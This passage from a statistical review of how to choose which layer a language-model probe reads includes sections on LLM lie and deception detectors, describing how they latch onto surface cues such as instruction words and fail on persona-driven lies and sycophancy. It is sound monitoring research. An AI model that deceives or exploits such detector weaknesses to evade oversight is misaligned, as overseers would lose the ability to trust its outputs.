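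A year later, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested two of these probes along with several others. For each probe, they held back part of its training data as a validation set and chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For most probes, this gave a layer somewhat below the middle of the network. For the two retested probes, it gave layers 4 and 5 of 80 (counting from 0), at about 6% and 8% of the depth.

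The first probe, here called the instruction probe, is trained on true scientific statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Only the instruction differs between the two classes, so a probe can succeed by detecting traces of the word "dishonest", which attention can carry to later tokens within a few layers. The validation examples use the same two instructions, so a probe that does this also scores well on them. If several layers reach the maximum score, the rule selects the earliest.

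The second (self-description) probe is the difference between the hidden states for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?" It is built from one pair of examples and has almost no validation data. The two words differ from the start, so even an early layer can separate them. This may not fully explain the choice of layer 5, because layer 32 was chosen for another probe built from a single yes-or-no pair.

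Von Klinski and colleagues considered layers 4 and 5 unfair to the probes. They chose again, this time by performance on a separate set of role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. This gave layer 22 for the instruction probe and layer 36 for the self-description probe, or 29% and 46% of the depth. They then tested both versions on five sets of true and false answers:

- Personas, original prompts: false answers that the model gave while playing someone like a conspiracy theorist, against true answers that it gave as an ordinary assistant.
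- Personas, shared prompt: the same answers, but with the persona's prompt in front of both.
- Likelihood: earlier turns in the conversation reward false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, and the false answer agrees with that belief.
- Compliance: the false answer follows an instruction about formatting, while the true answer breaks it.

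The following table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test set | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, original prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Personas, shared prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
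| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The later layer did better in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five. Some of the smaller differences could be noise. For instance, the likelihood test has 100 true and 100 false answers, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. But the largest differences, in both directions, are far greater than that.

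The early-layer probes mostly stay close to chance, on average within 0.05 of it for the instruction probe and 0.07 for the self-description probe. At the later layers, these average distances rise to 0.22 and 0.31. The later probes therefore respond much more strongly to these answers, but often to the wrong feature. On the persona belief test, the self-description probe at layer 36 ranked every pair in the wrong order.

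The instruction probe's results at layer 22 suggest that it learned to recognize an instruction, or obedience to one, instead of truth. It scored 0.862 when the false answers had a different prompt from the true ones, but only 0.438 when both had the same prompt. On the compliance test, it gave the false but obedient answer the higher score in 83% of pairs.

The self-description probe's score of 0.956 on the compliance test is probably not a real success. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed this probe's direction because that worked better in their own tests. All the other older probes ranked most of the compliance pairs the wrong way on this model, and a probe with the same error but a reversed direction would score close to 1.

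These results cast doubt on any high score from an early layer. The score may come from a surface feature that correlates with the label, such as a matching pair of names, a memorized word or a phrase in the prompt. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same correlation, so it can't reveal the problem, no matter how many examples it has. Detecting the problem requires examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label.

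For the bank, the feature might be the phrase "charged twice", if it appears in many of the labelled complaints and in no other messages. A probe at layer 4 that detects the phrase could score as well on the validation set as a probe at layer 20. But it would also flag the message "I thought I had been charged twice, but I was wrong. Sorry!" The bank could check for this by writing a few dozen such messages and testing the probe from each candidate layer on them.

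Including the difficult cases in the training data also helps, because the validation data will then contain them too. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a truth probe on both plain and negated statements and selected layer 18 using the ordinary validation rule. A layer that represented only whether two names belong together couldn't have scored well on that mixture. This probe differs from the instruction probe in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the result is what we would expect from the negation experiment.

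### How much the layer matters next to the data

When a probe has learned the wrong feature, reading a later layer doesn't fix it, but changing the training data sometimes can. Von Klinski and colleagues compared two probes at layer 20, both reading the token that ends the model's answer. One was trained on plain and negated facts. The other was also trained on questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the obedient answer is false. Adding these questions raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. That gain is partly circular, because the new examples target this weakness. But the AUROC on the personas with a shared prompt also rose, from 0.885 to 0.976, even though the training data contained no personas.

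In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) swept only the upper 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, but on more varied data. They trained linear probes to recognize correct answers to multiple-choice questions, using three sets of science questions separately. The scores at the middle layer equal the averages over nine datasets that they report elsewhere, so the sweep apparently shows how a probe trained on one dataset performs across all nine.

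| Training data | Layer 17 (% correct) | Best layer (% correct) | Last layer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 71.0 | 71.9 (layer 18) | 66.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.4 | 73.8 (layer 20) | 69.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 67.1 | 69.2 (layer 18) | 62.0 |

Damirchi and colleagues conclude that no single layer dominates, and they use this to argue for their own method, which tracks how the hidden states change across all the layers. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Reading layer 18 in all three cases would lower accuracy by 1.9 points with ARC-Easy and not at all with the other two. The curves are also too jagged to locate a peak precisely. With OpenBookQA, accuracy is 63.5% at layer 21, 57.8% at layer 22 and 66.4% at layer 23. One layer is unlikely to damage the information that much and the next to restore it, so most of this variation is probably noise from training the probes.

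The last layer scored 4 to 7 points below the best layer in all three cases. Two of the best layers are next to the lowest one tested, so layers below that might do better.

Testing a probe on a different dataset lowered its accuracy much more than reading the middle layer instead of the best one, which lowered it by 1 to 2 points. At the middle layer, the probe trained on OpenBookQA was 83% accurate on new questions from OpenBookQA and 65% accurate on average on the other eight datasets, a loss of 18 points. A probe trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, lost 33 points, falling from 84% to 51%.

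*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different combinations of layer, system prompt, training dataset and choice of tokens. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, while the layer explained 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%.

A share of variance can make an effect look smaller than it is. The spread in scores is the square root of the variance, so a share of 2.7% corresponds to about a sixth of the total spread, and 5.8% to about a quarter. The shares also depend on which options the experiment included. For Gemma, it tested layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, or 48% to 74% of the depth. Within that range, better prompts can probably improve a deception probe more than a finer choice of layer can. The experiment didn't include any layer as early as those where the negation probes failed.

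## How choosing the layer on test data inflates accuracy

In Damirchi and colleagues' sweep, the best layers beat layer 17 by 1 to 2 points, but scores sometimes differed by more than that between adjacent layers. A gain this small could appear even if all the layers were equally good. Test scores are noisy, so picking the layer with the highest one (the test-selected layer) favours layers that were lucky on the test set. The selected layer's score then falls on new data, on average by an amount called the selection optimism. This drop can be several points if the test set has a few hundred examples and a fraction of a point if it has tens of thousands.

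### The best of 32 equally good layers

Suppose the probes at all *L* layers have the same true accuracy *p*, and a researcher scores them on the same *n* test examples. Each score then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and is roughly normally distributed around *p*. If the probes also make their mistakes independently of each other, the highest score is on average

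$$E\big[\max_\ell \text{acc}(\ell)\big] \approx p + \sigma\, m_L$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of *L* draws from a standard normal distribution. For a single layer it is 0, and for 32 layers it is about 2.07. Every layer has the same true accuracy here, so the whole excess $\sigma m_L$ is selection optimism.

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, σ is 2.8 percentage points, and the best of 32 layers scores 5.9 points too high. The researcher would report about 86% for a probe that gets 80% of new texts right. The table gives two more cases. Its last column assumes that the layers make similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.9.

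| True accuracy | Test examples | Standard deviation of one score | Best of 32, independent mistakes | Best of 32, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 2.8 points | 85.9% | 81.9% |
| 80% | 36,000 | 0.2 points | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 50% | 100 | 5.0 points | 60.4% | 53.3% |

The middle row has as many examples as Wu and Wei's main test set, and its excess is under half a point. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

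In the last row, the probes perform at chance, yet the best one scores about 60%. An ordinary significance test on that layer alone would be misleading, because a probe at chance gets 60 or more out of 100 right less than 3% of the time, but with 32 independent probes, at least one does so in about 60% of sweeps.

### Layers that make the same mistakes

Independent mistakes are the worst case. Two neighbouring layers of a transformer have nearly the same residual stream, and their probes tend to fail on the same texts. To allow for this, we can split each layer's luck into a part *c* that all layers share and a part $e_\ell$ of its own:

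$$\text{acc}(\ell) = p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\; c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_\ell\right)$$

Here *c* and the $e_\ell$ are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between any two layers' scores. An unusually easy test set raises *c* and lifts all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which layer wins. Only the layers' own parts do, and the excess shrinks to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_L$$

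With ρ = 0.9, the square root is 0.32, and the inflation falls from 5.9 points to 1.9. At this correlation, any two probes that each get about 40 of the 200 texts wrong share about 37 of those mistakes, so they disagree on only six or seven texts. Even so, 1.9 points is almost four times the average gain that Odonnat and colleagues found when they moved from the last layer to a fixed 60% depth.

Anyone with the test predictions can estimate the excess without knowing ρ. If *d* is the share of test examples that one layer's probe gets right and another's gets wrong, the formula becomes

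$$m_L\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

In the example, *d* is 3.2%, which again gives 1.9 points. This estimate is rough because it uses one value of *d* for every pair of layers, while nearby layers such as 15 and 16 usually agree more than distant ones such as 5 and 25.

The same reasoning works for AUROC, with the standard error of the AUROC in place of σ. With the bank's 500 test messages, this standard error is about 0.01. If layers 12 to 28 of its model were equally good and the bank picked the one with the highest test AUROC, that AUROC would be about 0.018 too high if the layers' mistakes were independent, and about 0.006 too high if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.9.

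### When one layer is clearly best

Layers that are far behind hardly count as candidates. In the bank's sweep, layer 1 has an AUROC of 0.61, and no plausible amount of luck would put it ahead of layer 20. The simplest case has just two layers, one of which is truly better by δ. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, the selection optimism is

$$s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

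where φ is the standard normal density. With independent mistakes, about 80% accuracy and 200 examples, *s* is 4 points. The optimism is then 1.6 points if the layers are equally good, 1.0 if one is better by 4 points and only 0.2 if it is better by 8. The better layer would win such a contest almost every time, whether it was lucky or not, so winning says little about its luck.

When many layers near the peak are about equally accurate, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly. But the highest test score is more inflated, because any of those layers could have scored highest by chance.

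### More layers and more settings

The factor $m_L$ grows slowly with the number of candidate layers, from 1.77 for 16 layers to 2.43 for 80. In the example with 200 test texts and independent mistakes, a 16-layer model would look 5.0 points better than it is, and an 80-layer model 6.9 points better. A comparison of model sizes that picks each model's layer on the test set could thus favour the deepest model by up to 2 points. This bias is probably smaller in practice, since neighbouring layers of an 80-layer model are likely to be more alike than those of a 16-layer one.

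Choosing other settings on the test set also inflates measured accuracy. A researcher who tries 32 layers, three token positions and five strengths of the penalty on large weights has 480 candidates. The factor is then about 3.0, and the excess in the same example rises to 8.5 points.

A much larger search doesn't raise the factor much further. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in the lives of American children and their families. For 15,160 candidates, the factor is still just under 4. They call the bias the "winner's curse" and avoided it by choosing each model on one group of families and scoring it on another.

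### A gap that can't be negative

Layer sweeps often end with the claim that some middle layer beats the last one. If the researcher picks the middle layer by its test score, that claim is almost impossible to refute. The last layer is itself a candidate, so the gap can't be negative, as with Odonnat and colleagues' oracle gain. If 32 layers are equally good, the last one scores highest in only about one sweep out of 32, and the other sweeps seem to show that an earlier layer is better.

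The gap between the best layer and the last layer is good evidence of a real difference only if it is well above what chance would give. Chance errors in the last layer's accuracy average zero, so the expected gap between equally good layers equals the excess computed above, which is 5.9 points for 200 texts if the layers' mistakes are independent, or 1.9 points if their correlation is 0.9.

Averaging over many tasks helps only if the researcher averages before picking the layer. Suppose a researcher has 24 tasks of 200 texts each, with independent mistakes. If the researcher picks one layer by its average score over all the tasks, the chance errors mostly cancel, and the excess falls from 5.9 points to 1.2. If the researcher instead picks a layer for each task and then averages the 24 best scores, the excess stays at 5.9 because those scores are all too high.

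### The same bias in older statistics

Statisticians encountered this problem long before language models were probed, usually when using cross-validation. This method for small datasets holds out one part of the data at a time, trains on the rest and averages the scores on the held-out parts. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first clearly distinguishing between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

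In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) showed how misleading an error estimate can be when the same scores are used both to choose a model and to estimate its error. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets of gene measurements, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 measurements per sample. The measurements were random and had the same distribution in both classes, so there was nothing to learn. For each dataset, they chose the classifier settings with the lowest cross-validation error.

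The true error rate was 50%. After tuning, one type of classifier had a cross-validation error below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets, and another type did on 38%. An untuned classifier would do this well only about 0.3% of the time if its 40 predictions were independent. Cross-validated predictions are not quite independent, so this comparison is rough. On fresh samples from the same distribution, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

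The bias almost disappeared when Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside an outer round of cross-validation. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a later simulation study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, reached the same conclusion.

Even if each candidate's score is unbiased, the selected candidate's score can be too high. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, therefore argue that low variance in the scores is at least as important as lack of bias. If the scores vary a lot by chance, the selection fits that variation, much as a classifier can fit noise in its training data. In the formula for the layers, σ measures this variation. Forty samples with thousands of measurements each is an extreme case, but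 a probe trained on a few hundred texts with thousands of dimensions each isn't very different.

### A direct measurement on brain-signal models

The most direct measurement of how much choosing a layer on test data inflates scores comes from networks trained on EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp), not from language models. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five public models and one of their own on three datasets, using each model with both trained and random weights, for a total of 36 combinations. In each one, they fitted a linear probe at every internal stage of the network, picked the stage with the best validation score, and compared its test score with the highest test score of any stage.

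Choosing the stage on validation data lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. (The scores are AUROCs for two of the datasets and accuracies for the third.) Their results for the individual combinations show that the drop differs greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Test windows of 5 seconds | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
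| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or not | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

APAVA has by far the smallest test set, and it accounts for about three quarters of the overall average effect. On the other two datasets, the effect was between 1 and 2 points.

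The method of choosing also changed which stages seemed best. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage beat the output stage when stages were chosen on test data, but scored more than 0.01 below it when they were chosen on validation data. The apparent advantage was small in four of these nine cases, at under 0.01, but the largest was 0.105.

When validation data picked the stage, an intermediate stage still beat the output stage by more than 0.01 in 11 combinations. In the other 16, the chosen stage and the output stage were within 0.01 of each other. The largest remaining gap was 0.202, in Jeon and colleagues' own model on Lee2019. The same network with random weights had a gap of 0.183, so most of the gap comes from the network's design rather than its training.

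### What the drop includes

Jeon and colleagues call the drop a selection penalty. If $M_s$ is the score at stage *s* and $\hat{s}$ is the stage with the best validation score, the penalty is

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

They describe it as the amount that test selection adds to a result, but it is not the same as selection optimism. Let $s^*$ be the stage with the best test score and $\mu_s$ the score that stage *s* would get on average on fresh data. Then

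$$\pi = \underbrace{\left(M_{s^*}^{\text{test}} - \mu_{s^*}\right)}_{\text{luck of the test winner}} + \underbrace{\left(\mu_{s^*} - \mu_{\hat{s}}\right)}_{\text{real difference}} + \underbrace{\left(\mu_{\hat{s}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}\right)}_{\text{averages zero}}$$

Selection optimism is only the part of the measured accuracy that comes from luck when the layer is chosen on test data. That layer may also be better than the one chosen on validation data, and this part of the difference in accuracy is real.

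For example, suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 80% and another 75%, and the test set is large enough to measure both exactly. If the poorer layer happens to score higher on a small validation set, the penalty is 5 points. There is still no selection optimism, because 80% is the better layer's true accuracy.

Ordinary validation data similarly picked an early layer for the instruction probe of von Klinski and colleagues. On personas with their original prompts, the best of the 80 layers by test score beat that layer by at least 0.217. Much of this gap probably arose because the validation data let the probe score well by using the wrong feature, not because the best layer got lucky on the test set.

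If the validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same population, choosing a layer on either set works equally well on average. The real difference then averages out to zero, and the penalty is a fair measure of selection optimism. APAVA has almost equal numbers of validation and test windows (157 and 159), but Jeon and colleagues used a single fixed split, and the test windows come from only four people, who can easily differ from the people in the validation set.

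The average penalty there was 0.075, which seems too large to come from ordinary sampling error alone. If the 159 windows were independent, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. Picking the best of 12 stages (the number in Jeon and colleagues' own model) would then add about 0.04, even if the stages' errors were independent. For LaBraM, the best stage scored 0.989 on the test windows and the output stage scored 0.921, but the stage picked on the validation data scored 0.808. With only one split, we can't tell how much of the penalty arose because the best stage happened to suit the test people and how much because the validation people led to a poor choice.

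Choosing the stage on validation data was also unstable. Jeon and colleagues measured how much training had improved another model, LUNA, on APAVA, and got 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. The results differed because the stages' validation scores were nearly tied, so the two runs used different stages.

### Character probes

The best measurement of this inflation in language models comes from spelling experiments by Acharya and colleagues, who had 800 examples per task and divided the words into three groups. For each test group, they picked the layer that did best on the other two. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that of the layer with the highest accuracy over all three groups.

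The difference, averaged over models, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. This is about what the formula predicts: with 12 layers, 800 examples and 80% accuracy, the excess would be 0.023 if mistakes were independent and 0.007 if their correlation were 0.9. Like Jeon and colleagues' penalty, the difference also includes any accuracy lost by picking a poorer layer. Choosing a layer with two groups of words is less reliable than with three, so the selection optimism itself is probably a little smaller than these figures.

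Acharya and colleagues point out a small flaw in the check. The probes they scored on the other two groups were trained partly on the test group, so the choice of layer wasn't fully independent of the test data. They did not run a fully nested version.

They also checked whether deeper models gained an advantage from having more layers to choose from. In preliminary runs they had taken the best score from every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates. In the final version they probed 12 layers in every model, and the difference did not consistently grow with depth. This was expected because every model now had the same number of candidates, so it doesn't show that depth is harmless when every layer is probed. But switching to the final method, which also fixed a possible leak between the groups, lowered the average accuracy on any task by at most 0.021.

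### A check that may not have covered layers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a bias close to zero, at +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. They trained probes on 11 language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. In the main text, they describe using nested cross-validation, with the inner loop choosing both the layer and the number of dimensions to keep after compressing the hidden states.

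However, the protocol in the paper's appendix lists a search over the number of dimensions, from 1 to 16, but not over layers. The comparison also doesn't measure how much choosing the number of dimensions by its score inflates accuracy. It subtracts the nested result from the score with a fixed 8 dimensions, instead of from the best score across all the numbers of dimensions tried. The "bias" can be negative because the fixed choice can be worse than the tuned one. These figures are therefore no evidence that choosing the layer by its score is harmless.

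The formula suggests that the effect was small. With one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 817 questions, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.007. If 32 layers were equally good, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.015 too high if the layers' mistakes were independent, and about 0.005 too high if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.923 at the best layer and 0.87 at the last. Luck in picking the layer can't easily explain that gap of about 0.05. In all three GPT-2 models, the last layer was the best.

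### Close scores among the top layers

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict how badly a model will do on the next token. He used a different measure to score them: the rank correlation between their predictions and the model's actual loss, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the hidden state. He shortlisted the best layers in a first sweep, trained seven more probes at each, and kept the layer with the highest average score.

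The top three candidates in each model differed by less than 0.015 on this scale, and in Mistral 7B by only 0.0006. Carmichael takes this closeness as a limit on how much selection inflated the result. But it shows only that picking another of the three would hardly change the reported figure. All three were shortlisted for their high scores, so all three may have been lucky. If 32 layers were equally good and made independent mistakes, the top score would exceed its true value by about three times its lead over third place. Using seven probes doesn't remove this luck either, because they differ only in their starting weights and share the same text.

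Carmichael's comparison with a separate test set is more informative. The correlation was lower on the separate set in nine of 12 models, and higher by at most 0.006 in the other three. The average absolute change was 4.3% of the original value. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Carmichael attributes this drop to using three probes for the test instead of seven. If every model were equally likely to go up or down, nine or more of the 12 would fall about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the original correlations were somewhat inflated, and the declines may also reflect differences between the two sets of text. The ranking of the model families stayed the same.

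### Choices made after seeing the results

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) is one of the few probing papers that explain clearly how much the researchers had seen before they fixed the layer. They add a vector to a model's activations and test whether a probe, or the model's own answer, can locate the change. For the sweep, they chose the probe's layer on two random seeds and scored it on the third. But they report that they chose the fixed setting for their main analysis after looking at the sweep.

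The choice of setting can change accuracy far more than chance does. At one fixed setting in a model with 32 billion parameters, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answer only 37.7%. When the researchers selected the setting that suited the model's answer, that answer was right 89.6% of the time. A larger test set wouldn't reduce this kind of difference, because it comes from the settings rather than chance.

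Jeon and colleagues also disclose that they added the validation rule after seeing their first results, and that some figures in their released data still come from stages selected on test data. They cite those figures only as upper bounds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a choice made on the training data alone, so it couldn't bias the scores on the evaluation sets.

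### Why the effect is large in one case and small in another

The drop of 0.075 on APAVA and the 0.001 to 0.019 in the character study differ mainly because of the amount of independent test data. The number of rows in a dataset can be misleading here. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain, 600 EEG segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the question is how well a classifier will do on new people. If each person contributes *k* segments, and the correlation between two segments from the same person is *r*, the effective number of examples is

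$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

APAVA's test set has 159 windows, about 40 per person. Even a correlation of 0.1 between windows from the same person would reduce the 159 windows to about 33 effective examples and more than double the standard error. Acharya and colleagues' 800 examples cover 405 to 757 different words, depending on the task, so repetition reduces their effective number much less.

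Only some of this repetition affects which layer wins. A person whose recordings are hard to classify at every stage lowers all the scores together and doesn't change the winner. A person whose recordings are easy to classify at one stage and hard at another can change it. Text data can have the same problem. If most of the bank's test complaints came from one branch that uses a standard form, the winning layer might be the one where the probe best classifies complaints written on that form.

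The other likely reason is how similar the layers are. Carmichael found that scores in language models changed smoothly with depth over the upper 40–60% of the layers. The stages in the brain-signal models can be less alike. The stages of Jeon and colleagues' own model include filters and a patch-making step as well as transformer layers, so two stages may make quite different mistakes.

Accuracy doesn't always change smoothly from layer to layer, though. Damirchi and colleagues' curves are jagged, probably because of noise from training the probes. If a probe won because of a lucky training run, deploying that probe keeps the benefit, but training a new one at the same layer doesn't. Showing that one layer is better than another therefore requires several training runs as well as fresh test data.

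Selection could explain most of the 1 to 2 points by which Damirchi and colleagues' best layers beat layer 17. It is much less likely to explain the fall in accuracy near the top of the Qwen2.5 models. If the examples and the layers' mistakes were independent, the highest-scoring of 80 equally good layers would have an AUROC about 0.005 too high on a test set the size of Wu and Wei's main one. The smallest gain they found over the last layer was 0.018, in the 72B model. Their examples aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than this calculation gives, but the gains in the smaller models were as large as 0.085.

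## Ways of choosing a layer without the test set

A researcher can avoid selection optimism by choosing a layer before seeing any test scores. They can fix the depth in advance or compare layers on labelled data held out from the final test. Probes that read all the layers at once avoid the choice. The methods differ in how many labels they need and which mistakes they fail to prevent.

### A depth fixed in advance

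To use a fixed depth, the researcher multiplies the number of layers by a fraction such as 0.6, rounds the result and trains one probe at that layer. This choice needs no labels and can't inflate the test score, because it doesn't use the new data. The 60% rule worked fairly well on the text benchmarks.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, decided beforehand to read Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B each at about 0.44 of its depth. (This is 46–47% by the definition used here, because they count layers from 0.) Their probes predicted whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model gets a factual question right in at least one of six attempts.

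They then checked the choice by sweeping ten depths. The table averages their scores over the three properties and shows how far the AUROC at each fixed depth falls below the best of the ten in the same model.

| Fixed depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
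| 0.625 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 0.875 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

Sadeghi and Becker report that their depth of 0.44 came within 0.004 of the best in every model, and the largest loss for any single property was 0.006. Half depth would have done just as well, and a depth of 0.625 would have lost less than 0.01. The only bad choices were in roughly the first quarter of the network.

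All three properties are easy to read by mid-depth, so a fixed depth near the middle suits them. That depth would probably work badly for sums or for counting in long lists, which become readable late. A middle layer can also be later than the best one. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed the same Qwen3.5-9B for signs of an attack hidden in a tool's output and found that layer 2 of 32 worked best. Training two more probes, one at a lower layer and one at a higher layer, would give a researcher some warning of such cases, which a single probe can't provide.

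### Cross-validation on the training data

Cross-validation uses every training example to choose the layer. The researcher splits the training data into, for example, five parts, called folds, and trains five probes at each layer, leaving out a different fold each time. The researcher then picks the layer with the highest average score on the left-out folds and trains a final probe there on all five folds. For a model with 32 layers, this means training 161 probes, including the final one.

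In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio did this for three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for recognizing that a situation is high-stakes. To save compute, they scored the layers with a probe whose weights are the difference between the two class averages. They note that this slightly favours that kind of probe when they later compare it with others at the same layer.

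For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the choice depended almost entirely on the preference for the earliest layer. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar rule, which selected layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two deception probes.

Probes on the chosen layers did well on new examples of the same kind and much worse on other kinds. The best AUROC for high-stakes situations fell from 0.996 to 0.774 on real conversations, and for deception it fell from 1.000 to 0.706 on role-play scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio didn't try other layers on those sets, so it is unclear whether a different layer would have helped.

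### Why related examples belong in the same fold

The deception data consist of pairs of examples that contain the same true fact, one following an instruction to the model to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio always kept both examples in a pair in the same fold.

A small model shows why. Let the hidden state of a text be

$$h = c + s\,y\,u$$

where *c* is the part that comes from the fact, *y* is the label (+1 or −1), *u* is a direction of length 1 and *s* is the strength of the label along it. The probe's weights are the difference between the class averages of *n* training examples, half from each class. If the training set contains one relative of a validation example, with the same *c*, and *c* is unrelated to *u* and to the other facts, the validation example's average score is

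$$y\left(2s^2 \pm \frac{2\lVert c\rVert^2}{n}\right)$$

The sign is plus if the relative has the same label and minus if it has the opposite one. If the training set contains no relative, the second term disappears.

Splitting a pair therefore lowers the probe's score. With 400 training examples, the score has the wrong sign if *c* is more than 20 times as long as the label part. The effect is largest at layers where the wording of the fact dominates the hidden state, so it distorts the comparison between layers as well as the scores.

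Related examples with the same label can inflate a probe's score when they are split across folds. Suppose a customer sends the bank three complaints about one charge. If two are in the training folds and the third is in the scoring fold, the probe can classify the third correctly by recognizing the customer. This probably raises the scores of early layers most, because names and account numbers are easy to read there. Memorized words similarly gave Acharya and colleagues a perfect score at layer 2. The bank should keep all emails from one customer in the same fold.

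### Nested cross-validation

The winning layer's cross-validation score is too high, like a test-selected layer's, and nested cross-validation corrects this. For a 32-layer model with five outer and five inner folds, the steps are:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Split the remaining examples into five inner folds. At each of the 32 layers, train five probes, each on four inner folds, and average their scores on the inner folds left out.
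3. Keep the layer with the highest average, train one new probe there on all the remaining examples, and score it on the outer fold.
4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

Selecting the layer requires training 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 probes, and the outer scores require five more. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the general count for the selection as outer folds times inner folds times settings tried. Trying five penalty strengths at every layer would raise that count to 4,000.

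*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a version of nested cross-validation that takes less compute, and uses it to choose a probe's penalty. When one of the five outer folds is set aside, the other four serve as the inner folds, so each selection probe trains on three folds. Choosing among 32 layers this way would take 5 × 4 × 32 = 640 probes, but half of them are duplicates. A probe trained on folds 1, 2 and 3 can help choose the layer both when fold 4 is set aside and when fold 5 is. There are only ten ways to pick three folds out of five, so 320 probes are enough.

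The outer folds can pick different layers, as Baygin and colleagues note, so the average score measures the selection procedure, not any one layer. Five picks between layers 17 and 21 suggest a broad peak, whereas picks as scattered as 5, 19 and 30 suggest that the data aren't enough to identify the best layer. When the picks differ, averaging the AUROCs from each outer fold is safer than computing one AUROC from the pooled scores, since probes at different layers may score on different scales.

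Related examples have to stay together in the inner folds too. Cho and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same outer fold, but they describe balancing the inner folds only by label, so an inner split could separate the two answers.

### When nesting is unnecessary

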